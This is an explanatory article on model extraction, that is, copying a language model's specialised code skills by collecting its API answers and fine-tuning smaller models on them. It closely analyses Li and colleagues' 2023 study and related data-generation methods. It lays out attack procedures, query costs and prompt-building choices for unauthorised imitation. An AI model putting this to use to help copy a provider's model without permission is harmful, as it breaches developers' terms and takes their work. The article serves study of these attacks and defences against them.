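# Copying a language model's specialised skills through prompts alone

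## What it means to copy a model through its API

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and charge customers to send text to the models and get answers back. Anyone who collects enough of these answers can use them to train a second model. Researchers call this model extraction, or an imitation attack when the collector has no permission. The model that supplies the answers is the target (also called the "victim" or "teacher"), and the model trained on them is the copy (often called the "surrogate", "student" or "imitation model").

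The copy is a separate model, usually much smaller, that contains none of the target's weights. It gives similar answers to the target on the tasks the collector asked about and may be poor at everything else.

### The basic terms

One line of Python is enough to illustrate the vocabulary: `def f(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, a function that computes an average.

An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. A request to a language model names the model and carries some text:

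```python
reply = client.responses.create(
    model="target-model",
    input="Summarise in one sentence: def f(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)",
)
print(reply.output_text)   # Returns the average of a list of numbers.
```

The text after `input=` is the prompt. Access is black-box when the customer gets the reply and nothing from inside the model:

```python
reply.output_text       # the answer: available
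reply.usage             # how much text the provider bills for: available
target.weights          # not available
target.training_data    # not available
target.probabilities    # usually not available
```

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, but most customers see only the token it selects.

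A prompt may also include in-context examples, solved cases that show what kind of answer the user wants:

```
Code: def g(s): return s[::-1]
Summary: Returns the string reversed.

Code: def h(n): return n % 2 == 0
Summary: Returns whether n is even.

Code: def f(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)
Summary:
```

Chain-of-thought prompting asks for intermediate steps before the answer, which helps on problems that a model tends to get wrong in one go:

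```
What happens when f receives an empty list? Think step by step.

The sum of an empty list is 0. Its length is also 0.
Python cannot divide 0 by 0, so f raises ZeroDivisionError.
```

Both techniques leave the weights alone. Fine-tuning changes them. It takes an existing model and trains it further on a small, chosen set of examples, so that the desired output becomes more probable after each input:

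```python
pairs = [
    ("def f(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)", "Returns the average of a list of numbers."),
    ("def g(s): return s[::-1]", "Returns the string reversed."),
    # and thousands more
]
small_model = fine_tune(small_model, pairs)
```

If another model wrote the outputs, this is distillation:

```python
pairs = [(code, ask_target("Summarise in one sentence: " + code)) for code in functions]
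copy = fine_tune(small_model, pairs)
```

The word has a stricter sense as well. The newsletter Interconnects traces it to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Suppose the target, after writing "Returns the", gives "average" a probability of 0.6 and "mean" 0.35. A student in the 2015 sense learns both numbers. An API customer sees the word "average" and has to train on that. (The customer could send the same prompt a hundred times and count the words, at a hundred times the price.)

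Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, put the looser version into a formula. The attacker sends prompts x₁ to x_N, within some query budget, and records the target's answers M(x₁) to M(x_N). Training then looks for the copy M′ that minimises

Σ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)),

where L measures how far the copy's output is from the target's. The correct answer to xᵢ appears nowhere in the sum, so unless the attacker filters the data, the target's mistakes go into the training set along with everything else.

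Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the code can be identical whether or not the distillation is permitted. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for cases that often involve covert access and a breach of the developer's terms. OpenAI's services agreement, for example, forbids customers to use output to develop competing models, with a limited exception.

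### Weights, the whole range, or one skill

"Stealing a model" may mean different things, the most literal being to recover its weights. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, although [other attacks can recover parts]. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain a more fundamental limit for a common type of network in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. If you multiply all the weights and the bias going into one unit by a positive number, and divide the weights coming out by the same number, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Many sets of weights therefore behave identically, and querying cannot reveal which set the company uses.

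A second aim is to reproduce the target's whole range of behaviour, which requires prompts that cover everything from law and chemistry to poetry and small talk. An attacker who wants only one skill, such as translating Java into C#, can use every prompt for that skill. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) note that copying general ability typically takes substantially more data, and they consider copying a single skill the more relevant threat to models behind an API. Success is also easier to claim with a single skill, because the copy isn't expected to do anything else.

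### Task accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging a copy. Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity is the probability that it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. They also define functional equivalence, the extreme case in which the two models agree on every possible input.

Here is an invented test with five items. Each asks for a Python expression, and a program checks whether the expression works.

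| Task | Target's answer | Copy's answer | Copy correct? | Same text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last item of list `xs` | `xs[-1]` | `xs[len(xs)-1]` | yes | no |
| Is `n` even? | `n % 2 == 0` | `n % 2 == 0` | yes | yes |
| Reverse string `s` | `s[::-1]` | `"".join(reversed(s))` | yes | no |
| Count the words in `s` | `s.count(" ") + 1` | `len(s.split())` | yes | no |
| Largest number in `xs` | `max(xs)` | `sorted(xs)[-1]` | yes | no |

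The copy's task accuracy is 5 out of 5, while the target's is 4 because it miscounts words when a text has two spaces in a row. But the copy's fidelity is only 1 out of 5. A copy that repeated the target's text on every line, including the wrong word count, would have perfect fidelity but an accuracy of only 4.

Agreement depends on what counts as the same answer. If the test compared what the expressions do rather than how they look, the first copy would agree with the target on four items. When each question has a single right answer, good models must agree on most questions. For example, two models that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of the questions. Good models can differ far more on code and prose, since there are many correct ways to write a function or summarise one.

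A copied model can score relatively well on accuracy but poorly on fidelity. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six extraction methods against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with 1,000 prompts each, and trained 8-billion-parameter copies. Model Leeching produced a copy with 61.05% average accuracy, just below the best result of 61.12%. Its fidelity was the lowest of the six, at 0.073 on a measure of textual similarity, compared with 0.349 for the best method. Model Leeching keeps only the parsed answer from each response and discards the wording around it, which probably explains its low fidelity. The researchers measured accuracy on benchmark questions and fidelity on a separate set of open-ended prompts, so the two figures describe different outputs. The copies also started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already a capable model,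 so the 61% does not measure how much skill they took from the target.

Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a cheap substitute for a paid service needs accuracy, and would prefer a copy without the target's errors. Fidelity matters more to someone looking for inputs that make the target fail, because an input that makes a faithful copy fail is more likely to work on the original.

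### Two meanings of "prompts alone"

The phrase "copying a model through prompts alone" covers two procedures, and they make very different demands.

An attacker who can reach a model only through prompts can copy its specialised skills in two ways. The first is to collect the model's answers and fine-tune a smaller model on them, which produces new weights. The second involves no training. The attacker puts some of the collected answers into the smaller model's prompt as in-context examples, and does so again for every new question.

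```python
# First meaning: the collected pairs change the weights
copy = fine_tune(small_model, pairs)
copy.answer(new_code)

# Second meaning: the weights stay as they are
small_model.answer(as_examples(pairs[:3]) + new_code)
```

The first procedure needs training hardware and a model whose weights the attacker can change, but prompts can be short after training. The second works even if the attacker can only use the smaller model through someone else's API, and three good examples may be enough to try it. But those examples take up space in every prompt, the attacker pays to process them each time, and the smaller model must already have learned anything they don't convey. A result for one procedure is therefore weak evidence about the other.

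### What the attacker knows, pays for and cannot see

Liu and colleagues assume the attacker knows public facts about the target's field of use or model family. The attacker also chooses the task, the prompts and the model to train. Prompts for code tasks are rarely hard to get, since public repositories contain many functions that the attacker could ask a model to summarise.

Anyone copying a model through its API usually pays for both the prompts and the answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, 100,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, with answers of the same length, would cost $2,400.

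That sum leaves out the cost of reasoning. Current models often write a long, step-by-step reasoning trace before they answer, and the provider charges for it as output without showing it. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* includes a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 but sees only 162. With the same proportions, the bill in the example above would rise to about $15,000. That is still small compared with the cost of developing a leading model, but it is a substantial sum for a student.

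The attacker cannot obtain the model's raw reasoning trace. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's API documentation, no setting returns it. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but the API omits this summary by default on recent Claude models. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and offers summaries on some models. The attacker also lacks the target model's training data and, under the text-only conditions that Liu and colleagues study, its token probabilities. If the provider marks its answers or monitors for suspicious accounts, the attacker does not know the rules it uses.

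### Extraction research before 2023

The early attacks worked on much simpler models, and some had more to go on. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services that took in a row of numbers and returned a category with a confidence value. For one common model, logistic regression, the confidence p obeys

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β,

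where x is the input and w and β are the secret parameters. Each query gives one linear equation. With d input features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries normally suffice to solve for the entire model. Using models that they had trained themselves on Amazon's and BigML's services, the researchers built copies that matched the targets on every input tested, after between 650 and 4,013 queries.

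Such algebra doesn't work on a large network that returns text, and later work relied on training a copy. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied systems built on BERT, Google's public language model. They found that the queries did not have to make sense. A copy trained on the target's labels for random strings of words classified the sentiment of real sentences with 90.1% accuracy, against 93.1% for the target. Copies trained on nonsense did less well on harder tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. The attacker also had a large head start, because the target and the copy both began from the same public BERT, which already had most of the general knowledge of language.

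Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, came closer to the present situation because their targets were commercial products that returned free-form text without probabilities. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to translation systems from Google, Bing and Systran and trained models on the German translations. Every copy came within 0.6 points of its target on BLEU, a 0 to 100 score of overlap with a human translation. For instance, Bing scored 32.9 and its copy scored 32.4. They estimated that the data would cost $12,803 through Google's official API, or around $10 using a program that scraped a free online demo.

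A copy trained on a model's answers can equal the model's accuracy and still differ from it on a noticeable share of inputs, partly because training involves randomness. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a small image classifier on the same data, changing only random elements such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies agreed with the target on about 93.4% of test images. Reusing the target's random settings raised agreement only to 93.7%, because the graphics processors also added some randomness.

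Each of these targets did only one job, so it was clear what to copy. A general language model does thousands of jobs, and *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to copy a few of them, all related to code.

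## The 2023 study of copying code skills

Most attackers can't afford to build a copy as large as a commercial language model, but few developers need everything such a model can do. Li and colleagues therefore tried to copy single skills from a large model into much smaller ones. The first version of their study dates from March 2023, and they presented the final version in 2024 at ICSE, a software engineering conference.

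The researchers targeted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model they list at 175 billion parameters. GPT-4 existed when they finished, but its API was not yet open to the public. They built the copies from CodeT5 (220 million parameters) and CodeBERT (125 million), two public models already trained on large amounts of code.

CodeT5 can read and write, but CodeBERT is only an encoder, which turns text into numbers that represent it, so it needs an added decoder to write. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, uses a six-layer decoder with random starting weights, so a CodeBERT copy has to learn to write from the few thousand answers that the attacker collects. That probably explains why the best CodeBERT copy scored below the best CodeT5 copy on all three tasks in the study.

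### One dataset for the prompts, another for the test

The three tasks were code synthesis (writing Python from an English description), code translation (turning Java into C#) and code summarisation (describing a piece of code in a sentence). For each task, Li and colleagues used two public datasets. The proxy dataset represented data an attacker can easily find, and all the prompts came from it. The reference dataset represented data the attacker does not have, and they scored every model on its test portion.

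| Task | Proxy dataset | Prompts sent | Reference dataset | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | XLCoST | 2,000 | CoNaLa | 500 |
| Translation | XLCoST | 10,000 | CodeXGLUE | 1,000 |
| Summarisation | DualCODE | 8,000 | CodeSearchNet | about 15,000 |

(For synthesis, the text of the paper calls CoNaLa the proxy dataset. The table in the paper has it as the reference, which fits the 500 test items.)

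The two translation datasets contain very different code. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation* (2023) traces XLCoST to GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes solutions to programming problems in several languages. The CodeXGLUE pairs come from Lucene, POI, JGit and Antlr, four software projects that exist in both Java and C#. The copies were therefore trained on solutions to short exercises and tested on library code.

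Li and colleagues also trained the same small models on two other sets of data. One version learned from the proxy dataset's own answers. It started from the same weights as the copy and saw the same inputs, so any difference between the two comes from replacing the public answers with the target's. The other version learned from the training portion of the reference dataset, and shows what a developer with the right data could achieve without copying another model.

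### Three ways to ask

Every prompt had a question head, which gave the task, and a question body, which held the item to work on. The head for summarisation was "Summarize the following code in one sentence". This head stayed the same throughout the task and only the bodies changed, each taken from the proxy dataset, so a short loop could produce all 8,000 prompts.

The researchers compared three prompt schemes. Here they are for translation, with an invented head and body:

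```python
head = "Translate the following Java code into C#.\n"
body = "boolean isEmpty() { return size == 0; }\n"

# Zero-shot: only the question
answer = ask_target(head + body)

# In-context: a few solved examples first
answer = ask_target(head + solved_examples + body)

# Chain-of-thought: two requests for each item
question = head + body + "Let's think it step by step.\n"
reasoning = ask_target(question)
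answer = ask_target(question + reasoning +
                    "Therefore, the translated C# code is")
```

Under all three schemes, the training set paired each question with the final answer. The solved examples influenced what the target wrote but were left out of the pair. A copy could therefore learn to produce, without examples, the kind of answer the target produced with them.

A filter then discarded summaries with a length below 3 or above 256, and code that the parser tree-sitter could not read. Neither check tests whether an answer is right, so translated code that returns the wrong value will pass if its syntax is valid.

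Training took an average of 5 hours and 23 minutes on a machine with four A100 graphics processors. Li and colleagues trained each copy three times and reported the median score.

### How CodeBLEU scores a program

They scored summaries with BLEU, the measure of overlap that Wallace and colleagues used for translated sentences. For code they used CodeBLEU. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed it because BLEU treats a program as a string of words and ignores its structure. The formula adds up four comparisons between the generated program and a reference solution:

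CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weight + γ·Match_ast + δ·Match_df

Li and colleagues set all four weights to 0.25, so the score is a plain average on a scale from 0 to 100. Its parts are:

- BLEU, which counts the sequences of tokens that the two programs share.
- BLEU_weight, which compares single tokens and gives keywords such as `int` and `return` five times the weight of other tokens.
- Match_ast, which parses both programs into syntax trees and computes how many of the reference's subtrees also occur in the generated program. It ignores the names of variables and functions.
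- Match_df, which records where each variable gets its value and computes how many of the reference's links also occur in the generated program. It renames the variables first, so that different names do no harm.

In one example from Ren and colleagues, a generated function differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. The function is correct, but its four component scores are 75.71, 76.46, 100 and 100, which give a CodeBLEU of 88.04. In another example, a function that should return the mean of an array returns the wrong variable, yet it scores 95.47 on BLEU and 100 on the syntax tree. The data-flow component is meant to catch this kind of mistake, but it makes up only a quarter of the CodeBLEU score.

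Two results show what scores are realistic. Ren and colleagues had programming experts translate Java methods from the four projects mentioned above into C#, and the experts scored 84.75. On a task that involved writing Java from English descriptions, the best system scored only 30.96, although human judges gave its output an average of 3.1 out of 5. An English description leaves the programmer more choices than a Java original does, so good answers may look quite unlike the reference.

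### The main results

The table below has CodeBLEU scores for synthesis and translation and BLEU scores for summarisation. For the target and the copies, it gives the best result from the three prompt schemes.

| Task and small model | Target | Copy | Trained on public data | Trained on reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, CodeT5 | 27.51 | 24.84 | 11.53 | 24.21 |
| Synthesis, CodeBERT | 27.51 | 18.61 | 9.41 | 17.09 |
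| Translation, CodeT5 | 69.15 | 72.19 | 27.21 | 84.30 |
| Translation, CodeBERT | 69.15 | 68.58 | 24.82 | 79.05 |
| Summarisation, CodeT5 | 12.90 | 17.72 | 17.25 | 18.95 |
| Summarisation, CodeBERT | 12.90 | 14.09 | 12.20 | 14.87 |

Training on the target's answers worked much better than training on the public ones for translation and synthesis. In translation, CodeT5 scored 45 points (165%) higher and CodeBERT 44 points (176%) higher. In synthesis, the gains were 13 points (115%) for CodeT5 and 9 points (98%) for CodeBERT. The gains in summarisation were small, at 0.47 points (less than 3%) for CodeT5 and 1.89 points (15%) for CodeBERT.

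These percentages come directly from the table, with each gain divided by the score of the model trained on public data. The paper's averages are harder to use. Li and colleagues first give average improvements across synthesis and translation of 57.59% for CodeT5 and 56.62% for CodeBERT, then give 140.3% and 170.8% for the same comparison. The lower figures seem to be gains divided by the copy's score. The 170.8% given for CodeBERT matches the average of both small models on translation alone, while CodeBERT's own average over the two tasks is 137%.

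An attacker with a good dataset would often have no reason to copy the target. In translation, CodeT5 scored 12 points higher when trained on the reference data than when trained on the target's answers. Synthesis was the exception, as both copies did slightly better than the models trained on reference data. But the gap was only 0.63 points for CodeT5, and the paper does not give the spread across the three training runs.

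One example from the synthesis task shows how training on the target's answers could help. Both models were asked to decode the hexadecimal string `4a4b4c` to UTF-8. The model trained on public data wrote `hex = hex_decode(hex) return hex`, which is not valid Python. The copy wrote `bytes.fromhex('4a4b4c').decode('utf-8')`, which works.

### Did the copies match the target?

Li and colleagues conclude that the copies performed about as well as the target or better, with an average improvement of 10.33%. In the table, only the CodeT5 copies come close to that average. They scored 9.7% below the target in synthesis, 4.4% above it in translation and 37.4% above it in summarisation, an average of 10.7% above. The CodeBERT copies scored 32.4% below, 0.8% below and 9.2% above on the same tasks, an average of 8% below.

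The positive average for CodeT5 depends on summarisation, where the comparison is least meaningful. The target's BLEU score was only 12.90, and CodeT5 trained on public data scored more than 4 points higher without copying anything from the target. The researchers found that the target's summaries tended to be wordier than the references. For one Python function, the reference was "Patch a resource", while the target wrote a 16-word sentence that began "Update a resource by checking access" and went on to list the function's other steps. That is a fair description of the function, and a developer might well prefer it, but only 2 of the 16 words match the reference.

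Wordiness may not explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues say that the target is wordy when it gets no further context, but its best score under any scheme, including the one with examples, was 12.90. The CodeT5 copy learned from those answers and scored 17.72. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues describe removing stock openings such as "This function" from the target's summaries. If they cleaned the answers used for training but not the ones they scored, the copy had an advantage unrelated to skill.

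For synthesis, the copy's 24.84 is close to the target's 27.51, but all the scores are low, and CodeT5 did no better when it learned from the reference dataset itself. Scores this low make it hard to know how many of the programs worked. The target might have solved far more of the problems than the copy, even if its programs resembled the reference solutions only slightly more.

Translation offers the strongest evidence that a copy can equal its target, since the scores are high and the CodeT5 copy scored 3 points higher than its target. But the scores measure how closely the translations resemble the C# that the projects' own programmers wrote. The study did not run the translations or compare the copy's answers with the target's, so it did not measure fidelity.

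### How much of the translation gain is format?

The choice of prompt scheme made a larger difference in translation than anywhere else:

| Task and small model | Zero-shot | In-context | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, CodeT5 | 23.39 | 23.67 | 24.84 |
| Synthesis, CodeBERT | 15.99 | 16.59 | 18.61 |
| Translation, CodeT5 | 36.31 | 72.19 | 34.64 |
| Translation, CodeBERT | 37.13 | 68.58 | 34.68 |
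| Summarisation, CodeT5 | 10.95 | 17.72 | 12.25 |
| Summarisation, CodeBERT | 9.80 | 14.09 | 11.51 |

A few solved examples in each prompt almost doubled the CodeT5 copy's translation score, from 36.31 to 72.19. Li and colleagues attribute the benefit of examples to more accurate answers. But it seems unlikely that text-davinci-003 was bad at turning short Java functions into C# and became good at it after seeing a handful of them. The examples may mostly have shown it what the answer should look like. Here are two invented answers to the same request:

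```csharp
// A bare method
public bool IsEmpty() { return size == 0; }

// The same method inside a complete program
using System;
class Program {
    static int size = 0;
    static bool IsEmpty() { return size == 0; }
    static void Main() { Console.WriteLine(IsEmpty()); }
}
```

A bare method and a complete program can both translate the Java correctly. If the reference is a bare method, the complete program will score much worse on the two parts of the metric that count tokens, because most of its text has no counterpart in the reference. A copy trained on thousands of complete programs will write complete programs and lose the same points.

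There is some evidence for this explanation. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) gave GPT models the same Java-to-C# benchmark and varied only the layout of the prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 66.5 BLEU with a plain-text prompt and 78.4 with the same content in JSON, a structured data format. A later GPT-4 model scored 68.2 with plain text and 77.0 with Markdown. BLEU and CodeBLEU points are not interchangeable, but changing the layout moved GPT-3.5-turbo's score by about 12 points without adding any information about C#.

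In the earlier version of the paper by Li and colleagues, the CodeT5 copy's zero-shot and chain-of-thought scores are the same as in the final version (36.31 and 34.64), but its in-context score is 41.79 instead of 72.19, and the target's own best score is 37.79 instead of 69.15. The model trained on public data scored almost the same in both versions (27.57 and 27.21), so the test itself probably did not change much. The target was text-davinci-003 both times. Something about the in-context prompts or how the researchers processed the answers added about 30 points without any change in the model's ability.

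The format explanation does not fit easily with the study's rules, under which an attacker could build prompts only from the proxy dataset. The solved examples should therefore have come from XLCoST. If they taught the target to write like XLCoST, the copy should have scored close to the 27.21 of the model trained on XLCoST's own answers. Perhaps the examples only stopped the target from adding unwanted material, and the target's usual C# happens to resemble the code in the four projects. Or perhaps the examples in the final version looked more like the test data than the rules suggest.

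The examples may also have made some answers better. The share of translations that the parser rejected fell from 28.61% to 20.72%, although that too could be due to format. Most of the 36-point gain probably comes from format and style, but the published scores are not enough to reliably separate this from better answers. Running both sets of translations on test cases would show how much of the gain came from each.

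An attacker may not care about the distinction, because code that follows the expected conventions is easier to use, and the copy reproduces them without examples in its prompt. But 36 extra points do not mean that the copy gained twice as much translation skill from the target.

Examples mattered for summarisation as well. Without them, copying gave worse results than using free public data. With CodeT5, the zero-shot copy scored 10.95 and the chain-of-thought copy 12.25, compared with 17.25 for public data. Both schemes also did worse than public data with CodeBERT.

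Chain-of-thought prompting gave the best scores only in synthesis, where it beat in-context prompting by 1.17 points with CodeT5 and 2.02 with CodeBERT. To find out why, two of the researchers read 150 of the chain-of-thought responses for each task. Only 13 of the synthesis responses and 7 of the summarisation responses contained any meaningful reasoning. In the other summarisation responses, the explanation was the same as the final answer. Because so few synthesis responses contained reasoning, it is doubtful that reasoning produced the gain. Chain-of-thought prompting also took two requests per item, and the parser rejected 4.62% of the resulting programs, compared with 2.40% for in-context prompting.

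### How many examples and how many prompts

The target model could handle at most 4,097 tokens per request, including its answer, which left little room for long examples. Li and colleagues tried one to five examples on summarisation. They do not state the unit of cost.

| Examples in each prompt | CodeT5 copy | CodeBERT copy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.20 | 10.87 | 11.24 |
| 2 | 16.51 | 12.90 | 20.53 |
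| 3 | 17.05 | 13.95 | 30.97 |
| 4 | 17.72 | 14.09 | 42.85 |
| 5 | 16.96 | 13.88 | 53.29 |

Each added example raises the cost by roughly the same amount, because the attacker pays to send it with all 8,000 prompts. The scores rise quickly at first and peak at four examples. Going from three to four costs 38% more and adds 0.67 points for CodeT5 and 0.14 for CodeBERT, so Li and colleagues recommend three. With three examples, though, the CodeT5 copy scores 17.05 on this task, slightly less than the 17.25 that CodeT5 reached with public data.

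More prompts also helped, with diminishing returns. In synthesis, 5% of the prompts, or about 100, were enough for a copy to beat the model trained on public data by 42%, which works out to a CodeBLEU score of about 16.4. Using all 2,000 prompts raised the score to 24.84, so the first hundred produced over a third of the total gain. The researchers say the other two tasks behaved similarly.

The target's sampling settings mattered less. Temperature and top-p control how readily a model chooses less likely tokens. Li and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two on summarisation, using 50 prompts for each, and got the best answers with both at 0.5. Extreme values gave worse answers.

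### What the filter achieved

Li and colleagues found that, for summarisation, filtering shortened training by about 35% for CodeT5 and 15% for CodeBERT. Although the filter was meant partly to improve the training data, it lowered the copies' scores slightly, by at most 4%.

Even the time saving is hard to interpret. The filter rejected at most 12 of the 8,000 summaries (0.15%), according to the study's failure rates. Removing so few short texts cannot by itself make training a third faster. The researchers used early stopping, which ends a training run once the model stops improving, so the length of a run can vary for other reasons.

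The parser rejected far more answers in translation, between a fifth and well over a quarter of them. Many of those may have been good, because when Li and colleagues ran the same check on the test portion of the reference data, it rejected 17% of that as well. They explain that a single function taken out of its program lacks information the parser needs. An attacker who applies this filter to isolated functions will throw away a lot of usable code that they have already paid for.

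### A second target, and the limits of the study

Li and colleagues repeated the method with gpt-3.5-turbo, which cost a tenth as much to query, to test whether it worked on another model. The copies here are the CodeT5 ones.

| Task | text-davinci-003 | Its copy | gpt-3.5-turbo | Its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | 27.51 | 24.84 | 24.11 | 22.85 |
| Translation | 69.15 | 72.19 | 65.33 | 67.40 |
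| Summarisation | 12.90 | 17.72 | 12.20 | 16.51 |

The new copies reached about 93% of the scores of the old ones, so the cheaper target was much better value for an attacker. As before, the copy scored below its target in synthesis and above it in the other two tasks. This makes the results less likely to be peculiar to one model. However, both targets came from OpenAI, and the repeat used the same datasets and measures, so the same doubts about format and wordiness apply.

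The copies had one further use, as they helped the researchers find inputs that misled the target.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test GPT-4 or Claude 2 as targets, or newer open models such as StarCoder and WizardCoder as starting points for the copy. Other tasks, such as code completion, might give different results. They also left out competition problems, whose descriptions run to hundreds of tokens. Their preliminary tests suggested that such descriptions were often too long for the small models to learn from, and several solved examples would not have fitted within the target's 4,097-token limit. The study therefore covers short, self-contained pieces of code and provides little evidence about work on whole programs.

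They also recognise that two programs can do the same thing and still get a low CodeBLEU score. They discuss running each program on test cases instead, which they rejected because many of their snippets had no clear input and output.

Another concern was that CodeT5 and CodeBERT might have seen some of the test material before the experiment. CodeBERT had trained on CodeSearchNet, the source of the summarisation test. As a check, the researchers tested CodeT5 without any fine-tuning, and it scored 1.40 in synthesis, 4.38 in translation and 3.84 in summarisation. These low scores are only limited evidence against prior exposure, because a model that has never learned to perform a task may fail at it even if it knows the material. The models trained on public data are a better control, because they started with the same prior knowledge as the copies. Training on the target's answers instead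 of public data still made a large difference in synthesis and translation, but very little in summarisation.

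## Generating the prompts and filtering the answers

Li and colleagues took all their prompts from public datasets. Many skills have no public dataset, or only ones with the wrong kind of material. An attacker then has to generate the prompts as well as the answers, usually with a language model, which may be the target itself.

A prompt set covers a skill if it contains prompts similar to most of what users will later ask the copy to do. For code summarisation, that means functions in the right programming languages, of realistic length, that call the libraries real projects use. A set of ten thousand sorting functions would cover the skill poorly despite its size.

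### Extending a few seed tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks written by hand and used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to produce many more:

1. A prompt shows GPT-3 eight existing tasks, six of them written by people and two generated earlier, and asks for new ones.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
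3. GPT-3 writes an input and an output for the task. For classification it writes the output first and then an input to match. Otherwise the inputs tend to share one label (a task about spotting grammar errors, for example, gets mostly correct sentences).
4. A filter removes any task whose wording overlaps too much with an existing one. The rest join the pool, and the process starts again.

This produced 52,445 tasks with 82,439 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, measured by overlap with reference answers, on 119 language tasks it had not trained on. GPT-3 wrote its own training data, so no skill came from another model. It mostly learned to follow instructions, since the original version usually replied with irrelevant or repetitive text.

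One of the researchers checked 200 examples from the data and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% had an acceptable output. When Wang and colleagues kept the tasks and had a stronger OpenAI model write new outputs, the resulting model did 10% better in human ratings. An attacker can do the same by using a cheap model to invent tasks and paying for the target model only to answer them.

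### Making the tasks harder

Tasks generated this way are often easy. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, took Code Alpaca, a set of about 20,000 generated coding tasks, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them in rounds. Their method, Evol-Instruct, uses a prompt that begins "Please increase the difficulty of the given programming test question a bit". It then suggests a way to do so: add a requirement, replace a common requirement with a rarer one, demand more reasoning steps, include some wrong code as a distraction, or set stricter limits on time or memory. An invented task might develop like this:

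```
Original: Write a function that returns the largest number in a list.
Round 1:  Return the largest number that occurs exactly once.
Round 2:  Return None if no number occurs exactly once.
Round 3:  Go through the list only once.
```

GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the original tasks plus all the rewritten ones, planning to stop when its score on a separate set of problems fell. Three rounds gave the best results. Fine-tuning on the final dataset of about 78,000 examples raised the score of StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, from 33.6% to 57.3% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems with test cases.

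To check whether the gain came from harder tasks or from more of them, Luo and colleagues trained a separate model on each round, with 19,000 to 20,000 examples apiece. The model trained on the original tasks scored 45.7%, and the one trained on the first round of rewritten tasks scored 56.1%. The next three rounds gave 53.0%, 54.3% and 51.2%, so making the tasks harder after the first round brought no further gain. A model trained on the combined dataset, about four times as large, scored 59.8%.

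### Starting from real code

Code Alpaca's 20,000 tasks all come from 21 seeds, and Evol-Instruct changes them in only five ways. *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from real code to get more varied tasks. Its method, OSS-Instruct, takes between 1 and 15 consecutive lines from a public source file and asks a model such as ChatGPT to invent a problem inspired by them and solve it. The lines do not have to make sense alone. In one case, a single shell command that ran a script called `makeErrorFile.py` led to a problem about generating an error file from a dataset.

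The researchers collected 80,000 snippets, half in Python and the rest in eight other languages, and produced about 75,000 problems and solutions from them. Training on these raised CodeLlama-Python-7B from 37.8% to 60.4% on HumanEval. A WizardCoder model built on the same CodeLlama model scored 48.2%. The methods also work together, since further training the model trained on snippet-based problems with 110,000 examples in the style of Evol-Instruct raised its score to 70.7%.

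Wei and colleagues also tried training directly on public code, using 75,000 functions paired with their programmers' comments. This made no difference in Python and lowered the average score in six other languages from 29.6% to 24.1%. They suspect the comments were too noisy and inconsistent. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in translation and synthesis, where the target's answers made better training data than public ones.

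Another of their experiments makes it harder to say how much of a copy's skill comes from its target. They generated 20,000 examples with Mixtral, an open model that scored 39.6% on HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with many more tests. Training on these examples raised CodeLlama's score from 34.1% to 55.5%, far above Mixtral's and the same as that of the version trained on the full 75,000 examples. Much of the ability was probably already in CodeLlama, and training brought it out.

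### OpenThoughts-Agent and current practice

Recent work trains agents, which are models that carry out a task over many turns by running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Each "answer" an attacker collects from an agent is a record of the entire session. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 experiments on how to build a dataset of such records. They wanted to help open research, but an attacker would have to make the same choices.

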